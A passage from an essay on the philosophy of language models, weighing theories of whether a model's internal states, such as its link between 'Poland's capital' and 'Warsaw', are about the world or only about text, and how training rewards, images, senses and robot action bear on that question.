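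They also hold that we can't tell what a model's internal states mean from its training data or objective, only from how those states relate to one another. This is almost the opposite of the historical account. In their view, the two copies of the map of Europe would have the same meaning, since everything in them is related in the same way.

The theory works well for fiction. Earlier research recovered a map of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*, and "Mordor" has a meaning although there is no such place. The theory works less well for a real country such as Poland. After the government's move, a model that links "capital of Poland" with "Warsaw" still has a coherent set of concepts, but it is wrong because "Poland" refers to a particular country, whose government is no longer in Warsaw.

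Piantadosi and Hill say that we can determine what concepts refer to from the right relationships between them. Carnap hoped for something similar from structural definite descriptions, which work only if we know which relations they describe and no symmetry lets two objects fit the same description. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that there are endless possible coherent networks of concepts, so something outside a network has to connect it to our world. Conceptual roles can explain a good deal of what "capital" means, but they can't explain on their own why "Warsaw" refers to Warsaw.

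### Are language models only about acceptable text?

Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* treats a language model as a tool that people use to learn about something else, like a city map or a scientific model. Ruyant argues that norms of proper use determine what such a tool represents. If you try to find your way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon, you are misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon.

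Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of acceptable texts. Its makers define this class by filtering the training data, using sources such as Wikipedia as a standard of quality, and by training the model to behave like a helpful assistant. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction. The model helps us imagine how such a conversation would go if it followed the makers' norms, and anyone who takes the answers as statements about the world is misusing the model.

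Ruyant gives three reasons for thinking that the model's outputs represent language and not the world:

- Many tokens are fragments of words. Some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and these fragments don't stand for parts of anything in the world.
- The training data consist of text. Someone who wanted a model of the world would have trained it on data about the world.
- The makers call these systems language models.

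None of these arguments is very strong. The letters of "cat" don't stand for parts of a cat, but the word still refers to cats. A historian who knows a battle only from written records can still write about the battle. The name engineers chose for a method doesn't determine what its results are about.

Ruyant's theory also seems to allow a different answer. Norms of use can come from makers, institutions or established practice, and many people now use chatbots to find out about the world. Ruyant replies that this is a misuse, which sellers encourage, and that the models do best at processing language. But when makers train a model for accuracy and offer it as a source of answers, "Kraków" becomes the acceptable answer because the capital is Kraków, so we can't describe the class of acceptable texts without mentioning the world.

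Even if Ruyant is right about chatbots, their internal maps could still be about real places. A novelist writing a fictional conversation set in London can use an accurate street map to get a route right.

### What exactly did the training reward?

Shea's idea of use rules out the asteroids, but it can leave more than one answer. Williams follows Shea in saying that the frog's states represent flies, or perhaps nutritious objects. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the philosopher Karen Neander, who also appeals to natural selection, takes the corresponding states in toads to represent small, dark, moving objects. These philosophers agree about what the animals do and why that behavior evolved, but disagree about what the states represent.

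The same problem arises for "Warsaw". Whenever training rewarded that answer, it was true, it was common in texts and the raters believed it. To find out which of these mattered, we have to ask what training would have rewarded if only some of them had held. Suppose training continues just after the capital moves to Kraków.

| What decides the reward | Does training still reward "Warsaw"? |
|---|---|
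| The next word in existing texts | Yes |
| The opinion of raters who haven't heard about the move | Yes |
| A list of correct answers that nobody has updated | Yes |
| Whether a parcel for the Polish parliament reaches it | No |

Human feedback can separate truth from popularity, since informed raters will prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" however often people get it wrong, but it can't separate truth from what the raters believe. It still differs from pre-training in an important way, because raters who learned about the move would say that their earlier ratings had been mistaken, whereas an old text containing "Warsaw" would stay the same. But then the raters' aim of rewarding the truth makes the answer wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because people also acquire concepts through others who already have them, but it means that a model's success conditions partly depend on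 what its trainers intended.

Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as proofs and programs. A proof checker rejects an invalid step no matter how many people make the same mistake. Training on such tasks strengthens the case that some of a model's states are about numbers or programs rather than about what people write. But a program can pass its tests and still contain a bug, so a model could have learned only what passes. And for questions about capital cities, someone would still have to supply the automatic checker with the answers.

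### Would more senses help?

Adding images to a model's training data doesn't by itself make its internal structure about the world. The model CLIP learns to match photographs with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it is a worse candidate for intrinsic meaning than a text-only model trained to give true answers, because CLIP's training rewards correct pairing whether or not the caption is true.

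They take the idea further with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does from birth. Scientists fit it to millions of people and train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds of a person's experience from the previous few. The network would connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch, the sound of a kick and the movement of a leg.

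Yet the network is in much the same position as a language model, because it predicts recordings that people made while they dealt with the world. Connecting "football" with an image connects one internal representation with another, and we can ask what makes either of them about footballs. If those people had spent their lives in a perfect simulation, the recordings would be the same and the network would predict them equally well.

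Richer data would still help, because they would include many things that nobody writes down and add relations that distinguish otherwise interchangeable objects, as the bus route did for the tram stops. But Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world was already about what people can learn through all their senses, so adding senses doesn't remove Newman's objection.

Acting in the world helps only if the results affect the model's training. In a robot called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and other software carries them out. The language model doesn't learn from whether the apple arrives, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think the robot's body adds nothing to what the model represents. In a 2020 experiment by Hill and others, by contrast, an agent in a virtual room learned that an unfamiliar object was called a "dax"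 and earned a reward only if it then picked up the right object.

Newer robots are closer to this second case. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, which learn from images, language, and the robot's joint positions and movements. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot bring about a particular result. Such training would stop rewarding "Warsaw" when the parcel failed to arrive.

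A reader of the post, Wojciech Kryszak, replied that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller so that it behaves successfully. If such tuning is enough for representation, a controller that keeps an oven at the right temperature represents the temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since they don't claim that representing something requires a mind. But this kind of aboutness then involves so little that a model could have it and be no closer to understanding Poland than the controller is to understanding heat.

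An internal structure may also be partly about the world and partly about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of language models may not match human concepts, because the models' training is so unlike human life. A state might stand for something like "the city that well-informed people name as Poland's capital", which is partly about Poland and partly about what people say. We have no ordinary word for this because we rarely need one.
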